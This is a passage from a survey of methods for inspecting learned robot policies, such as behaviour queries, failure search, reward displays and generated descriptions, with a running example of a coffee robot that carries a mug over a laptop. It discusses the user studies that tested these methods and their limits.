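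On a simulated highway, for example, a user can ask for clips in which the car starts in the top lane and ends in the bottom one. If the car always seems to wait for a gap, the user can then ask for clips in which it stays behind another car throughout. Users build these queries from menus, which allow 30,000 combinations for the highway. Amitai and colleagues chose menus after people in pilot studies typed free-form requests such as "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log", which are too vague for a program to interpret.

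The system translates each query into *linear temporal logic*, a notation for how facts change over time. In this notation, $F$ means "at some point" and $G$ means "from then on". A query for the coffee robot might be

$$(\text{near end} \wedge \text{clear}) \wedge F\,\neg\text{clear} \wedge FG\,\text{far end}.$$

The query matches runs in which the mug starts at the near end of the table and clear of the laptop, at some point is not clear of the laptop, and finally reaches the far end and stays there. The search algorithm reads each stored run forwards until a match is complete, then backwards to find where the match began. In a test with ten queries, translating the query, searching and making the video took less than two seconds on average.

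ASQ-IT needs neither a value function nor access to the policy's internals, so it would also work for a policy trained by imitation, where most of the scores for critical states can't be used.

### How well people found a planted fault

The first of two user studies tested whether laypeople understand the menus. Forty people matched queries to clips and to written descriptions, and the researchers excluded two who finished suspiciously fast. On four of the six questions, about 90% of answers were right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the constraint on the middle of the clip. When asked what else they wanted to see, participants mostly named critical situations, such as obstacles on the road or an approaching emergency vehicle. The system's logic could express these only with difficulty or not at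 all.

The second study tested whether queries help people diagnose a fault. The researchers built a car that drove normally until it was in the second lane with another car just below it on the screen. From then on, it tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning watched two clips of the car, learned that it was trying to hit other cars, and suggested what might have triggered this. Eight then tested their ideas with ASQ-IT, while five watched clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the version of HIGHLIGHTS that avoids near-duplicates.

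| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger among the first guesses | 2 | 4 |
| Exact trigger as the final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Clips watched while testing guesses (average) | 30 | 47 |

Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS users had the right idea but dropped it for a vaguer one. They could not request the clips that would have confirmed it, and they complained that the videos often showed the moments before a crash but not what triggered it. ASQ-IT users could request clips with the second lane but not the other car, or the reverse.

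Amitai and colleagues call this a clear advantage, but the sample is too small to establish one. If the displays were equally good and five of the 13 participants would have succeeded regardless of which they used, at least four of those five would be in the ASQ-IT group by chance about 32% of the time. The paper's first author also sat with every participant and encouraged them to think aloud.

The task was easier than the coffee robot owner's in two ways. Participants knew that a fault existed and what it looked like, whereas an owner has to discover both. The trigger was also a combination of two menu options. Participants could not have found a trigger such as the other car's colour, because the menus had no predicate for colour.

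Queries can also find only what is in the library. If every stored delivery has the laptop in the middle of the table, a query for the mug passing over the laptop returns nothing. This only means that the situation never arose, but the owner may take it as good news. Queries can also filter out failures by accident. One participant asked for clips that end in a certain lane, hoping to see the car crash on the way, and the experimenter had to explain that the system only shows clips that satisfy the query. Similarly, an owner who asks for deliveries that end at the far end of the table won't see those in which the mug fell off halfway.

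### Questions about a team of robots

Questions about a team of robots are harder to answer when the team has no central controller. Each robot acts on what it can observe, so no single policy fixes the order of the team's tasks. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, represent each simulated run as a *Hasse diagram*, a chart with an arrow from one task to another only where the order is known. Suppose one robot finishes task A and then joins a second robot for task C, while a third does task B elsewhere. The diagram has an arrow from A to C but none between B and C, because no robot observed which of those two came first.

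The software uses these diagrams to answer three types of question: when certain robots do a task, why they don't do it under given conditions, and what the team does afterwards. It looks for the shortest logical formula that separates the situations where the task happened from those where it didn't, then turns it into a sentence. The sentence uses "must" for known conditions and "may" for unordered ones. In the example, A must be complete before C, and B may need to be.

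Boggess and colleagues ran one user study on the summaries and another on the answers. In each study, every participant used both the new method and a baseline that the researchers had adapted from single-robot methods.

- **Summaries:** Twenty people answered six questions with each display, for example about which robots could do a task or whether one task always came before another. The new display listed who did what, the rules about order, and the three most frequent plans from 100 simulated runs with their likelihoods. The baseline showed a separate flowchart for each robot. People got 4.25 questions right on average with the new display and 3.1 with the baseline (p ≤ 0.01). They rated the new display higher only for completeness.
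- **Answers:** Twenty-one people read answers about a search-and-rescue team with four robots and four tasks, then predicted what the team would do. They predicted significantly better with the new answers for all three types of question, and rated those answers higher on all seven scales.

The large effects in the second study are partly due to a weak baseline, which never mentioned uncertain conditions. The new answers may also become less useful for bigger robot teams. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the software's answers to "when" questions contained 153 "may" conditions and no other kind.

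The researchers chose the questions in advance, so these participants did not ask their own. They also predicted behaviour in grid worlds rather than judging whether it was faulty. The studies therefore give evidence that the answers work as explanations, but they don't show that people would ask the questions that expose a fault.

### Sampling situations by what the robot does

*Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) generates new examples, whereas a query to a library can only retrieve what the simulator has already produced. The researchers used it to find plausible images that make an image classifier respond in a specified way. When they requested scenes without a sphere that the classifier would confidently label as containing one, the method produced a picture of cylinders and cubes that the classifier was 97.1% confident contained a sphere. When they removed one small red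 cylinder, its confidence fell to 0.1%. The method also found scenes without cylinders in which the classifier confidently counted two, a mistake it never made with high confidence on the 15,000 ordinary test images.

The same group extended the idea to robots. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020), in *RoCUS*, start with a probability $p(t)$ for each situation $t$, which expresses how likely the robot is to meet it. The user defines a behaviour $b(t)$ that a program can measure in a simulated run, such as the length of the path, and a target value $b^*$. The method then draws situations with probability

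$$p(t \mid b^*) \propto p(t)\, e^{-(b(t)-b^*)^2 / 2\sigma^2}.$$

The exponential is 1 when the behaviour matches the target exactly and falls towards 0 as the behaviour moves away from the target. The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. Users set $\sigma$ indirectly by choosing roughly what share of ordinary runs should count as a match, and the software works out $\sigma$ from a batch of those runs. Another mode has no target value and looks for runs in which the behaviour is as large or as small as possible.

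Zhou and colleagues tried this in simulation on a point-like robot that steers around obstacles and on a seven-jointed arm that reaches under a divided table. The point robot's policy, trained by imitation, tended to pass obstacles on the left. It also stayed very close to them, which the researchers attribute to demonstrations that did the same. One controller for the arm reached its target less than 15% of the time. When the researchers sampled its most successful runs, every target was on the left, because the arm's elbow or forearm tended to catch on the divider when it reached to the right. Increasing the safety margin around the divider's edges from 10 to 20 centimetres greatly improved the controller.

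The method's developers made these discoveries themselves. Neither paper tested the examples on other people, and Zhou and colleagues leave an interface for end users to future work.

### "Mug passes within 10 cm of the laptop"

Take the coffee robot that has learned to follow the right-hand edge of the table. Its owner asks for deliveries in which the mug passes within 10 centimetres of the laptop. The formula needs a target value rather than a limit, so let $b$ be the number of centimetres by which the mug stays outside the 10-centimetre zone, with a target of 0. A mug that passes 15 centimetres away has $b = 5$, and one that enters the zone has $b = 0$. With $\sigma = 2$ centimetres and some invented probabilities for the laptop's position, the calculation looks like this:

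| Laptop's position | Share of ordinary deliveries | Closest approach | Match | Share of clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-hand edge | 20% | 60 cm | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Middle | 65% | 30 cm | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Right of the middle | 10% | 15 cm | 0.04 | 8% |
| Near the right-hand edge | 4% | 5 cm | 1 | 74% |
| At the right-hand edge | 1% | 0 cm | 1 | 18% |

One in 20 ordinary deliveries enters the zone, but about nine in ten clips show a delivery that does. Out of ten clips, the owner can expect about two with coffee directly above the keyboard.

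A real table has far too many possible arrangements to list, so the software takes a random walk through them. It simulates one delivery and multiplies the plausibility of the situation by the match. Then it shifts the laptop a little and repeats the calculation. It moves to the new situation if the new product is higher, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old one. It would therefore move from "near the edge" (0.04 × 1) to "at the edge" (0.01 × 1) one time in four. In the long run, it visits each situation in proportion to its product. Zhou and colleagues ran 10,000 steps, which took one to three hours on an ordinary computer with a graphics card, and discarded the first half. The same search would take about a week if a learned video model had to generate 10,000 one-minute deliveries in real time.

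The owner could also simulate 1,000 random deliveries and watch the ten in which the mug came closest to the laptop. About ten of the 1,000 would have the laptop right at the edge, so the owner would see almost nothing else. Zhou and colleagues object to this kind of selection because it concentrates on extremes. They give the example of a self-driving car for New York City that swerves wildly when it meets a farm animal at 60 miles per hour. A tester would rather know that it swerves somewhat when a pedestrian steps towards it at low speed. The coffee robot's owner does most need to see the extremes, but watching only those would hide that near misses are four times as common.

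Unlike a display of critical states, the search doesn't use the robot's own estimates of what matters. It needs only the simulated positions of the mug and the laptop and the probabilities in the second column. If the developer assumed that laptops always stand in the middle of the table, the search would never test a laptop at the edge. It would return deliveries in which the mug is 30 centimetres from the laptop, and the owner would conclude that the robot keeps mugs away from laptops.

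### Automated failure search for robot arms

More recent methods start from the task's definition of failure instead of a query. They are relevant to VLAs because, according to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), these models remain well short of human-level reliability, and it is extremely hard to tell why they succeed or fail. A search that only has to run the policy can find failures without explaining them.

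*ROBOGATE* (2026) defines such a search for robots that pick up objects and put them down. It varies eight properties of the situation, including friction, the object's weight and shape, and the number of obstacles. It sorts failures into missed grasps, lost grips, collisions and running out of time, and allows no collisions. This could help somebody decide whether to deploy a robot by showing which objects are too slippery or too heavy for it. But it would not reveal the problem with the coffee robot, because it counts carrying a mug above a keyboard as a success if the mug doesn't touch the keyboard or spill. The eight properties also include the number of obstacles but not whether one is a laptop.

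*I-FailSense* (2025) summarises RoboMD, a system that uses reinforcement learning to train a second program to explore where a robot arm's policy fails. Other researchers have searched for instructions that cause language-conditioned robot models to fail, but only in simulation.

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) predicts how often a policy will fail under changed conditions without testing it under them. An image-editing model alters photographs from the start of ordinary runs, for example by adding a person beside the table. The software passes each edited photograph through the policy's network and measures how far the network's internal response is from its responses to familiar scenes. If this distance exceeds a threshold for 40% of the edited photographs, the predicted success rate is 60%. The researchers set the threshold so that the same calculation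 gives the correct success rate for unaltered scenes.

They compared the predictions with more than 500 real trials of two imitation-trained policies, neither of them a VLA, under twelve changed conditions. On average, the predicted success rates were off by 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The method correctly predicted that raising or lowering the table would reduce success much more than having a person stand nearby. When the table height changed by a few centimetres, one policy's success rate fell from about 65% to about 10%, although it had trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations.

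This gives a deployer a success rate for each condition. That is enough to decide against using the robot at a different table, but it doesn't show what goes wrong. The prediction also relies on the policy's internal response, so it has the same weakness as critical states. If the coffee robot's network ignores laptops, it responds to a photograph with the laptop at the edge almost exactly as it does to a familiar photograph, so the software predicts no problem.

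### What questions and searches miss

An owner can only ask about things that occur to them. An owner who thinks to ask how close the mug gets to the laptop could instead have moved the laptop in the simulator. The query spares them from searching for the position that reveals the problem, and it helps more when the danger depends on a combination, such as a laptop at the edge and a chair that blocks the arm.

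A search with a broad measure can find hazards that nobody thought of. If the software looks for runs in which the mug passes over any object, it finds the laptop. It also finds placemats and newspapers, so the owner has to decide which objects matter, but this is much easier than listing every hazard in advance. The simulator still has to contain the object, and the measure has to cover the kind of harm in question. For example, a search based on the mug's path won't reveal that the robot wakes the baby.

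Searches and questions also work well in sequence. The HIGHLIGHTS users in the fault-finding study began with better guesses but could not test them. Amitai and colleagues suggest that people start with a summary and then ask questions. A failure search could also serve as the starting point. When it finds coffee above a newspaper, the owner may well think of the laptop and ask about it.

Booth and colleagues warn that a system may still have defects when a search finds no bad examples, and that users might come to trust it too much as a result.

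### Failure reels and how often failures happen

A successful search creates the opposite risk, that people will reject a robot that rarely fails. Suppose one coffee robot endangers a laptop in 5% of deliveries and another in 0.1%, and the software searches until it finds ten failures for each. Each owner then watches ten clips of coffee held above a keyboard, and both may reject their robots.

Captioning the clips with the failure rate would let people tell the two robots apart. The software has to estimate that rate from ordinary rollouts, because a search for failures finds them more often than they normally occur. RoCUS already runs a batch of ordinary rollouts to set $\sigma$. Estimating the rate of a rare failure takes thousands of rollouts, as the earlier calculation showed, but nobody has to watch them if a program can measure the distance between the mug and the laptop. The caption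 could then read "50 of 1,000 ordinary deliveries" for one robot and "1 of 1,000" for the other.

An overall rate still depends on the developer's assumptions about how people use their tables. The edge-following robot passes over the keyboard in 1% of deliveries only because the example assumes that 1% of laptops are at the right-hand edge. For an owner who always works there, it would do so in every delivery and soon ruin a laptop. Rates for separate conditions, like those from Majumdar and colleagues, avoid this problem. The statement "whenever the laptop is at the right-hand edge, the mug passes over it" is true in every kitchen, and owners can tell whether it applies to them because they know where they keep their laptops.

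It is unclear whether people would use such numbers well. People answered more questions correctly with the team summaries by Boggess and colleagues, which included frequencies, than with the baseline, but the two displays also differed in several other ways. None of these experiments tested whether people shown the same failures would decide differently about deploying the robot if they were also told how often those failures occur.

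## Showing which features and rewards the robot has learned

Queries and failure searches show people what a robot does, but that isn't always enough to tell what it has learned. For example, two coffee robots might both lose 1 point for each metre they travel. Robot A also loses 2 points if the mug passes over a laptop, while Robot B has no laptop feature. In a room without a laptop they always choose the same route, so the owner couldn't tell them apart even after watching a thousand deliveries there.

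Under the inequality behind machine teaching, a viewer who sees a robot choose route $\xi$ over route $\xi'$ can learn about its weights only through the difference in features, $\phi(\xi) - \phi(\xi')$. Without a laptop in the room, the laptop feature is 0 for every route, so its difference is also 0, and the robot's choice is consistent with any laptop weight, including zero.

### When one more demonstration would do

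A single rollout with a laptop on the direct route would show the difference between the robots. If the direct route is 2 metres long and the detour 3 metres, Robot A scores −4 for the direct route and −3 for the detour, so it takes the detour. Robot B scores −2 and −3, so it goes straight over the laptop. An owner who thinks to test with a laptop, and whose simulator contains one, doesn't need to see the robot's features. The rollout also tests the robot's weights and policy, which a feature list doesn't.

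The scene has to isolate the right object, though. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), which presents a method called FLEX for correcting a robot's features in ordinary language, includes a test sequence in which a scene fails to do this. A coffee robot has learned to avoid laptops but has no feature for phones. A phone lies so close to the laptop that the robot avoids both, so the person watching sees nothing to correct. The fault appears only when the phone is there without the laptop.

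Showing people the robot's representation is most useful when nobody has thought of a scene that would reveal what the robot has learned, or when the simulator has no model of the relevant object. It can also save time, because a list of 20 features fits on one screen, while testing 20 kinds of object separately takes at least 20 rollouts.

But the owner has to notice what is missing from the list. In the Pong study of critical states, leaving out an obvious situation had no significant effect on people's trust. Robot B's list would contain only "length of route", and an owner who isn't thinking about laptops may not notice the omission. Listing every object on the table and marking the ones that affect the robot's score would probably help, because the laptop would then appear as "ignored". The software would need a separate object detector for this, since Robot B's own features don't represent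 laptops.

### Four displays of the same reward

Software can list the features with their weights, show the reward of particular states, show the best and worst routes, or split the value of each action into its parts. For the table with a laptop on the direct route, the two robots would produce these displays:

| Display | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Features and weights | Length: −1 per metre; laptop: −2 | Length: −1 per metre |
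| Reward of a state, apart from travel | Mug above laptop: −2; above bare table: 0 | 0 in both places |
| Best and worst of the two routes | Best: detour; worst: over the laptop | Best: over the laptop; worst: detour |
| Decomposed value, direct route | Length: −2; laptop: −2 | Length: −2 |
| Decomposed value, detour | Length: −3; laptop: 0 | Length: −3 |

Only the list of features and weights lets people tell the robots apart without imagining a laptop on the table, but its numbers are easy to misread. If the designer measures length in centimetres instead of metres, the weight for length becomes −0.01 and the laptop looks 200 times as important as length, although Robot A behaves exactly as before. "Will travel up to 2 extra metres to avoid a laptop" describes the same trade-off whichever unit the designer uses.

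The reward of a single state is easier to judge, but the robot can score a state correctly for the wrong reason. If the laptop always stands on a placemat, a low score for positions above the laptop might come from a penalty for placemats. Showing the route the robot scores lowest is useful because a robot that works properly never takes it, so people watching ordinary rollouts don't see what the robot is avoiding.

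For decomposed values, the software has to learn a separate prediction for each kind of reward, such that

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i Q_i(s,a),$$

where $Q_i$ is the future reward of type $i$ that the robot expects after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The screen can then show one bar per type of reward for each available action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested such bars on 124 people, who watched an agent play a simple strategy game. The experiment also used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the scene that the agent is focusing on. People's descriptions of how the agent worked were significantly better than the control group's only when they had both the bars and the maps.

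### How well people understand a displayed reward

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared many ways of displaying reward functions of varying complexity. The more features the reward had, the less people understood it and the higher their mental workload. Giving people the reward information directly worked well at every level of complexity, but workload was higher when they received all or nearly all of it. Abstractions, which group related features, helped people understand the reward better than the other indirect displays did, and were associated with lower workload when the reward was complex. For the coffee robot, an abstraction might be a single entry for "electronics" instead of separate ones for the laptop, phone and charger.

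Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, proposed four metrics for how well a person understands a robot's reward, and found that they reflect two separate components. *Feature alignment* is how closely the person's features and weights match the robot's, and *policy alignment* is how closely the resulting behaviour matches. A test should cover both, because an owner who wrongly believes that Robot B avoids laptops would still predict its route perfectly in any room without a laptop.

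Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, used one metric of each kind. For *feature ranking*, people put features in order of importance. If $W_H$ is the set of pairwise comparisons in the person's ranking and $W_{GT}$ the set in the true one, the score is

$$FR = \frac{|W_H \cap W_{GT}|}{|W_H \cup W_{GT}|}.$$

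Suppose the true order is laptop, tilt, length, and the owner answers laptop, length, tilt. Two of the three pairwise comparisons agree. The two rankings contain four distinct comparisons in total, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5.

For *best demonstration*, people draw the route they think is best under the reward they were shown. The score is

$$BD = 1 - \frac{R(\xi^*) - R(\xi_H)}{R(\xi^*) - R(\xi^-)},$$

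where $\xi^*$ is the best route, $\xi_H$ the person's route and $\xi^-$ the worst possible one. If Robot A's best route scores −3 and its worst −7, an owner who draws the direct route over the laptop (−4) gets 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

The displays in this study were heat maps that gave several grid squares or colours the same shade. Sanneman and colleagues described each map by two numbers. *Distortion* is the mean squared error a viewer would make by reading rewards off the map as well as possible. *Complexity* is the amount of information about the features that the map retains, in bits. For example, if four squares are worth 1.0, 0.8, −0.8 and −1.0, giving them all one shade has a complexity of 0 bits and a distortion of 0.82. Using one shade for the good squares and another for the bad ones has a complexity of 1 bit and a distortion of 0.01. The researchers used an algorithm to search for groupings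 that keep as much information about the reward as possible for a given complexity. They also made deliberately poor maps, for example by grouping squares by column regardless of reward, to vary distortion separately from complexity.

Participants saw maps with one to eight regions. After the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks or gave incomplete answers, 45 participants remained in a grid-navigation study and another 45 in a study where rewards depended on colour. The researchers measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire.

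| Rewards | Ranking score and distortion | Route score and distortion | Workload and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, changing gradually | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, changing gradually | −0.47 | not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, changing in steps | −0.40 | not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

The numbers are rank correlations. Less distorted maps led to better rankings everywhere, but to better routes only in the grid, where the map and the task had the same layout. In the colour task, people had to look up each sample's colour on a separate map. When the researchers combined both kinds of grid, a fitted line gave a workload of 80 for a map with no information and 147 for one with 2 bits. The same analysis predicted a route score of about 1 but a ranking score of only 0.35 for a map without distortion,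 so people could apparently find a good route without being able to say how the squares compared.

Some of the correlation with distortion is unsurprising, because people learn little from a map that groups squares by column when the reward has nothing to do with columns. Choosing a map by its average error can also hide an important square. Suppose a table has 100 squares, and the one with the laptop is worth −1 while the others are worth 0. A map with a single shade for the whole table has a distortion of 0.0099, which would count as excellent in this study. The fitted line predicts an almost perfect route score for this map, even though it hides the one square the owner cares about. A grouping meant for checking a robot would have to weight errors by the harm they could cause, and somebody would have to estimate that harm.

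### Robots that say which feature they are unsure about

A robot can also show what it has inferred while a person is still teaching it. In some of the methods that Habibian and colleagues reviewed, the robot asks a person to choose between two motions. The person sees only the motions and has to work out which feature the robot is asking about. If the motions differ in length as well as in distance to the laptop, the owner might think the robot is asking about speed.

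Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, built a robot that names the feature. They start from the problem that lessons may vary because the teacher doesn't care about something or because the teacher wasn't paying attention to it. Their model gives each feature $i$ its own level of attention $\beta_i$ as well as a weight $\theta_i$:

$$P(\xi) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i \theta_i \phi_i(\xi)\right).$$

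Only the product of $\beta_i$ and $\theta_i$ affects the lessons. If the product for the laptop feature is close to 0, the robot can't tell whether its owner doesn't mind having coffee above the keyboard or was concentrating on keeping the mug upright.

The robot measures how much each feature varies from lesson to lesson. If the mug's tilt stays within 2 degrees but its distance to the laptop ranges from 10 to 60 centimetres, the teacher was probably controlling the tilt and not the distance. To judge how much variation is normal, the software simulates teachers who try to control a feature and teachers who ignore it. It then estimates which set of features the real teacher most likely neglected. The robot says something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for more lessons.

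Merker and colleagues tested the wording of the robot's requests, but not its detection of neglected features, on 12 people who guided a real Franka robot arm by hand as it carried a mug. They told participants to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. Each participant gave new lessons after each of three kinds of request. In one, the robot only asked for lessons. In another, it first carried the mug according to the reward it had learned. In the third, it named the neglected feature.

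| | Request only | Rollout first | Feature named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in normalised reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload (NASA Task Load Index) | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Participants who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Naming the feature led to significantly different rewards from the other two requests (p < 0.001), but not to significantly different workload or preference. The comparison of rewards is uneven, however, because the learning software gave the new lessons a special weighting when the robot had named a feature, on the assumption that people attended to that feature. The other conditions provided no basis for this weighting. When the researchers applied the same weighting in every condition, the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). Without the weighting, even the lessons that followed a named feature made the reward slightly worse (−0.017). Most of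 the benefit may therefore come from giving the software information about what the teacher was concentrating on.

Participants' reports of which feature they emphasised are more relevant to inspecting a robot before deployment. After watching the rollout, participants often emphasised the wrong feature. They knew all four objectives and could see the real arm move, but they still could not reliably tell which feature was at fault. After the robot named a feature, nearly all of them emphasised it. The sample was small. The researchers also made sure the robot always named the right feature, so the study doesn't show what happens when it names the wrong one. Some participants still preferred the rollout because they found it easier to repair a motion they had seen.

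A person who hears "distance to the laptop" learns that the robot represents this feature and is unsure about it, but doesn't learn its other features or any weights. Robot B could never say this, because it can only name features it has. The robot that learned to follow the edge of the table would also say nothing. The mug's distance to the laptop varied as little across lessons as its distance to the edge, and the method treats low variation as a sign of careful teaching. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes features vary independently, which they often don't.

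### Correcting the features in ordinary language

FLEX lets the person start the conversation. Somebody watches the robot and types a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model then edits the robot's list of features in three steps:

1. **Add:** It checks whether the existing features cover the correction. If not, it proposes a new one, such as distance to the laptop, and writes code to compute it.
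2. **Generalise:** It infers the purpose of the correction and broadens features to match, for example from laptops to all electronics.
3. **Mask:** It goes through the list and removes features that seem irrelevant, such as distance to a bowl.

The robot learns weights for the edited features from demonstrations. In seven grid-world tests, each needing a different combination of edits, it earned 91% to 100% of the attainable reward. Methods that could only add or only remove features sometimes fell below 65%.

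Twelve people then used FLEX and two simpler methods to correct a simulated arm. They gave each method five corrections in a row while the objects on the table changed, and rated FLEX significantly higher than the other two for understanding what they wanted. The researchers used simulation because some alternatives moved the arm erratically. They later tested the typed corrections with demonstrations recorded on a real arm.

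These participants never saw the representation they were editing. Their screen had the simulated robot, three camera views, a text box, and buttons that replayed the robot's current motion and the correct one. They could find a fault by comparing the two replays, which the owner of a new robot cannot do. The study therefore shows that people can describe a visible difference well enough for a language model to act on it, but not that they can discover a fault in an unfamiliar robot.

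Showing the list would be easy because FLEX's features already have readable names. It would also help owners catch the language model's mistakes. When the researchers ran each step separately 105 times, adding went wrong in 8.6% of trials, generalising in 5.7% and masking in 3.8%. If those errors are independent, about one correction in six leads to at least one wrong edit. An owner who asked the robot to protect a laptop could check whether the new entry also covers the phone.

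Feature names can mislead, however. The researchers give the language model an example function called "distance to book", which returns 0 when the gripper is further from the book than a set margin and a larger number the closer the gripper gets. A robot that avoids books would therefore need a negative weight on this feature. Anyone reading "distance to book: −2" would conclude the opposite, that the robot loses points for being far away. A display could instead test the function on a few positions and label it by what it does, as in "loses points near books".

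FLEX uses corrections only to decide which features matter. If the owner says "stay even further away from the laptop", the robot keeps the laptop feature but ignores the request for a larger distance. A list of features without weights would then look correct even if the robot still passed too close to the laptop.

### Features that have no name

Many newer robots don't have a list to print. Their representation is the activity of a neural network, and no single number in it necessarily stands for anything a person would recognise. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, worked with a network that turns each camera image into 32 unnamed numbers. They define alignment through similarity instead of names. Take three videos $i$, $j$ and $k$. The robot's representation $\phi$ treats $i$ as more like $j$ than like $k$ if

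$$d(\phi(o^i), \phi(o^j)) < d(\phi(o^i), \phi(o^k)),$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two videos in the network's numbers. The robot and the person are aligned to the extent that they agree on such comparisons.

Tian and colleagues trained the network to agree with rankings of 150 sets of three videos. A program simulated the person by ranking the videos according to a known reward. In their example, the network's attention shifted during training from the robot's gripper to the objects and the area where they belonged. The resulting reward led robots to avoid an off-limits zone about as well as the true reward did. However, a real user would have seen only the videos.

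The same comparisons could also show people what the robot has learned. Suppose one video shows the mug passing over a laptop, another shows it passing over a placemat, and a third shows it going around both. If the network places the first two videos very close together and the third far away, a screen could show the owner that the robot treats the first two deliveries as nearly the same. Most owners would spot the problem without needing a name for the feature, provided someone had included a video with a laptop.

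Another option is to learn a reward that people can read from the start. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* describes rewards in the form of decision trees, in which each branch tests something about the input. The trees are trained on people's choices between pairs of runs and can take images as input without anyone defining features by hand. Agents trained with these rewards often performed about as well as agents trained with rewards from larger neural networks. The paper proposes the trees as a tool for checking whether a reward is aligned, and explains each branch by pooling the inputs that reach it. Viewers still have to do some interpretation, because a branch where every image shows a laptop on a placemat could be testing for the laptop or the placemat.

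Vision-language-action models complicate the two-robot case. A model pretrained on a huge collection of images almost certainly has internal activity that responds to laptops, whether or not its policy avoids them. If a researcher collects the camera images that most strongly activate one internal feature and nearly all of them contain laptops, "laptop" would be a reasonable label for the feature. But this would establish only that the network detects laptops. To find out whether the policy uses the feature, the researcher could suppress it and repeat the same simulated delivery. If the mug takes the same route either way, the feature doesn't influence the route in that scene, and its label is no evidence that the robot will avoid laptops.

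A screen that listed "laptop" among such a model's features could therefore mislead an owner more than Robot B's short list, because it would appear to answer the question. The studies above showed participants heat maps, bars, robot motions or the name of a feature that researchers had defined. None asked people to judge a policy from labels attached to the internal features of a vision-language-action model, so they don't show whether such labels would help an owner reject the robot that ignores the laptop.

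## Describing a policy in words

An owner given a list of features must still work out what the robot will do with them. A sentence such as "I follow the right-hand edge of the table, even if a laptop is there" would save that work. Software can generate such a sentence from recordings of the policy's behaviour, from a simpler model of the policy or from a planned motion. In all these methods, a program separate from the policy writes the text, whereas in some newer robots the model that picks the actions also writes the text. A separate program can describe a policy that has no language ability, but it can use only the data its designers let it observe.

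### Filling in a template

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system that describes a robot's controller in sentences and answers questions about it. They applied it to controllers with hand-written rules and to policies trained by reinforcement learning, including neural networks. The method has four steps:

1. The software records the robot's states and actions while the controller runs.
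2. It labels each recorded state with *predicates*, the kind of true-or-false tests that ASQ-IT's menus use, such as "a person is near".
3. It gathers the states in which the robot takes a particular action and looks for the shortest logical expression that covers them and no others.
4. It puts this expression into a sentence template, such as "I [action] when [condition]".

Suppose the coffee robot has two predicates, and the recordings show this behaviour:

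| Person near | Mug held | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Wait |
| Yes | No | Wait |
| No | Yes | Carry the mug |
| No | No | Pick up the mug |

Write $P$ for "a person is near" and $M$ for "the mug is held". The robot waits in the states covered by

$$(P \wedge M) \vee (P \wedge \neg M) = P \wedge (M \vee \neg M) = P.$$

The description leaves out the mug because the robot waits whether or not it is holding one. The template then produces "I wait when a person is near", which loses no information. People can also use the same table to answer a narrower question, such as when the robot picks up the mug (when no person is near and it isn't already holding one).

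The description depends on which states the software has recorded. Suppose no recording shows a person near the robot while its gripper is empty. The software could cover only the recorded states and write "I wait when a person is near and I am holding the mug". Or it could assume whichever behavior in the missing case makes the description shorter, and write "I wait when a person is near", but that sentence includes a guess about a situation that nobody has tested.

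The description also depends on the predicates. If the designer wrote none about laptops, no sentence can mention a laptop. The software may be able to detect that a predicate is missing, because the robot will sometimes take different actions in states with identical labels, and then no exact expression exists. More predicates would help, but each one doubles the number of possible combinations, so 20 predicates give about a million.

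Template sentences can also describe a robot that learned from demonstrations. In *Self-Explainable Robots in Remote Environments*, Chiyah Garcia, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on five demonstrations in which an operator drove a Husky robot around an inspection site. The networks predict the robot's path for the next five seconds, and the software works out which nearby objects affect that prediction. It then fills in templates to produce sentences like "Turning left to avoid a barrel".

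Testing whether an object affects the robot's path is a useful safeguard against mentioning irrelevant objects. If the coffee robot follows the right-hand edge, moving the laptop doesn't change its predicted path, so the description doesn't need to mention the laptop. The word "avoid" is riskier because it implies a purpose, which the template supplies. The analysis shows only that the barrel affects the path. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues left evaluating these sentences to future work.

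### False sentences and vague ones

A *faithful description* is true of what the policy does, including in situations the reader hasn't seen. A description is unfaithful if it is false in any situation. One that is true in every situation can still be too vague to expose a fault in the policy.

With the same invented laptop positions as before, the robot that follows the right-hand edge brings the mug within 10 centimetres of the laptop in 5% of deliveries and carries it over the keyboard in 1%.

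| Sentence | Deliveries it fits | What the owner learns |
|---|---|---|
| "I never carry the mug over a laptop" | 99% | The opposite of the truth about the fault |
| "I keep the mug at least 10 cm from laptops" | 95% | The opposite of the truth about the fault |
| "I take the mug to the far end without touching the laptop" | 100% | Nothing about the fault |
| "I follow the right-hand edge, even if a laptop is there" | 100% | The fault |

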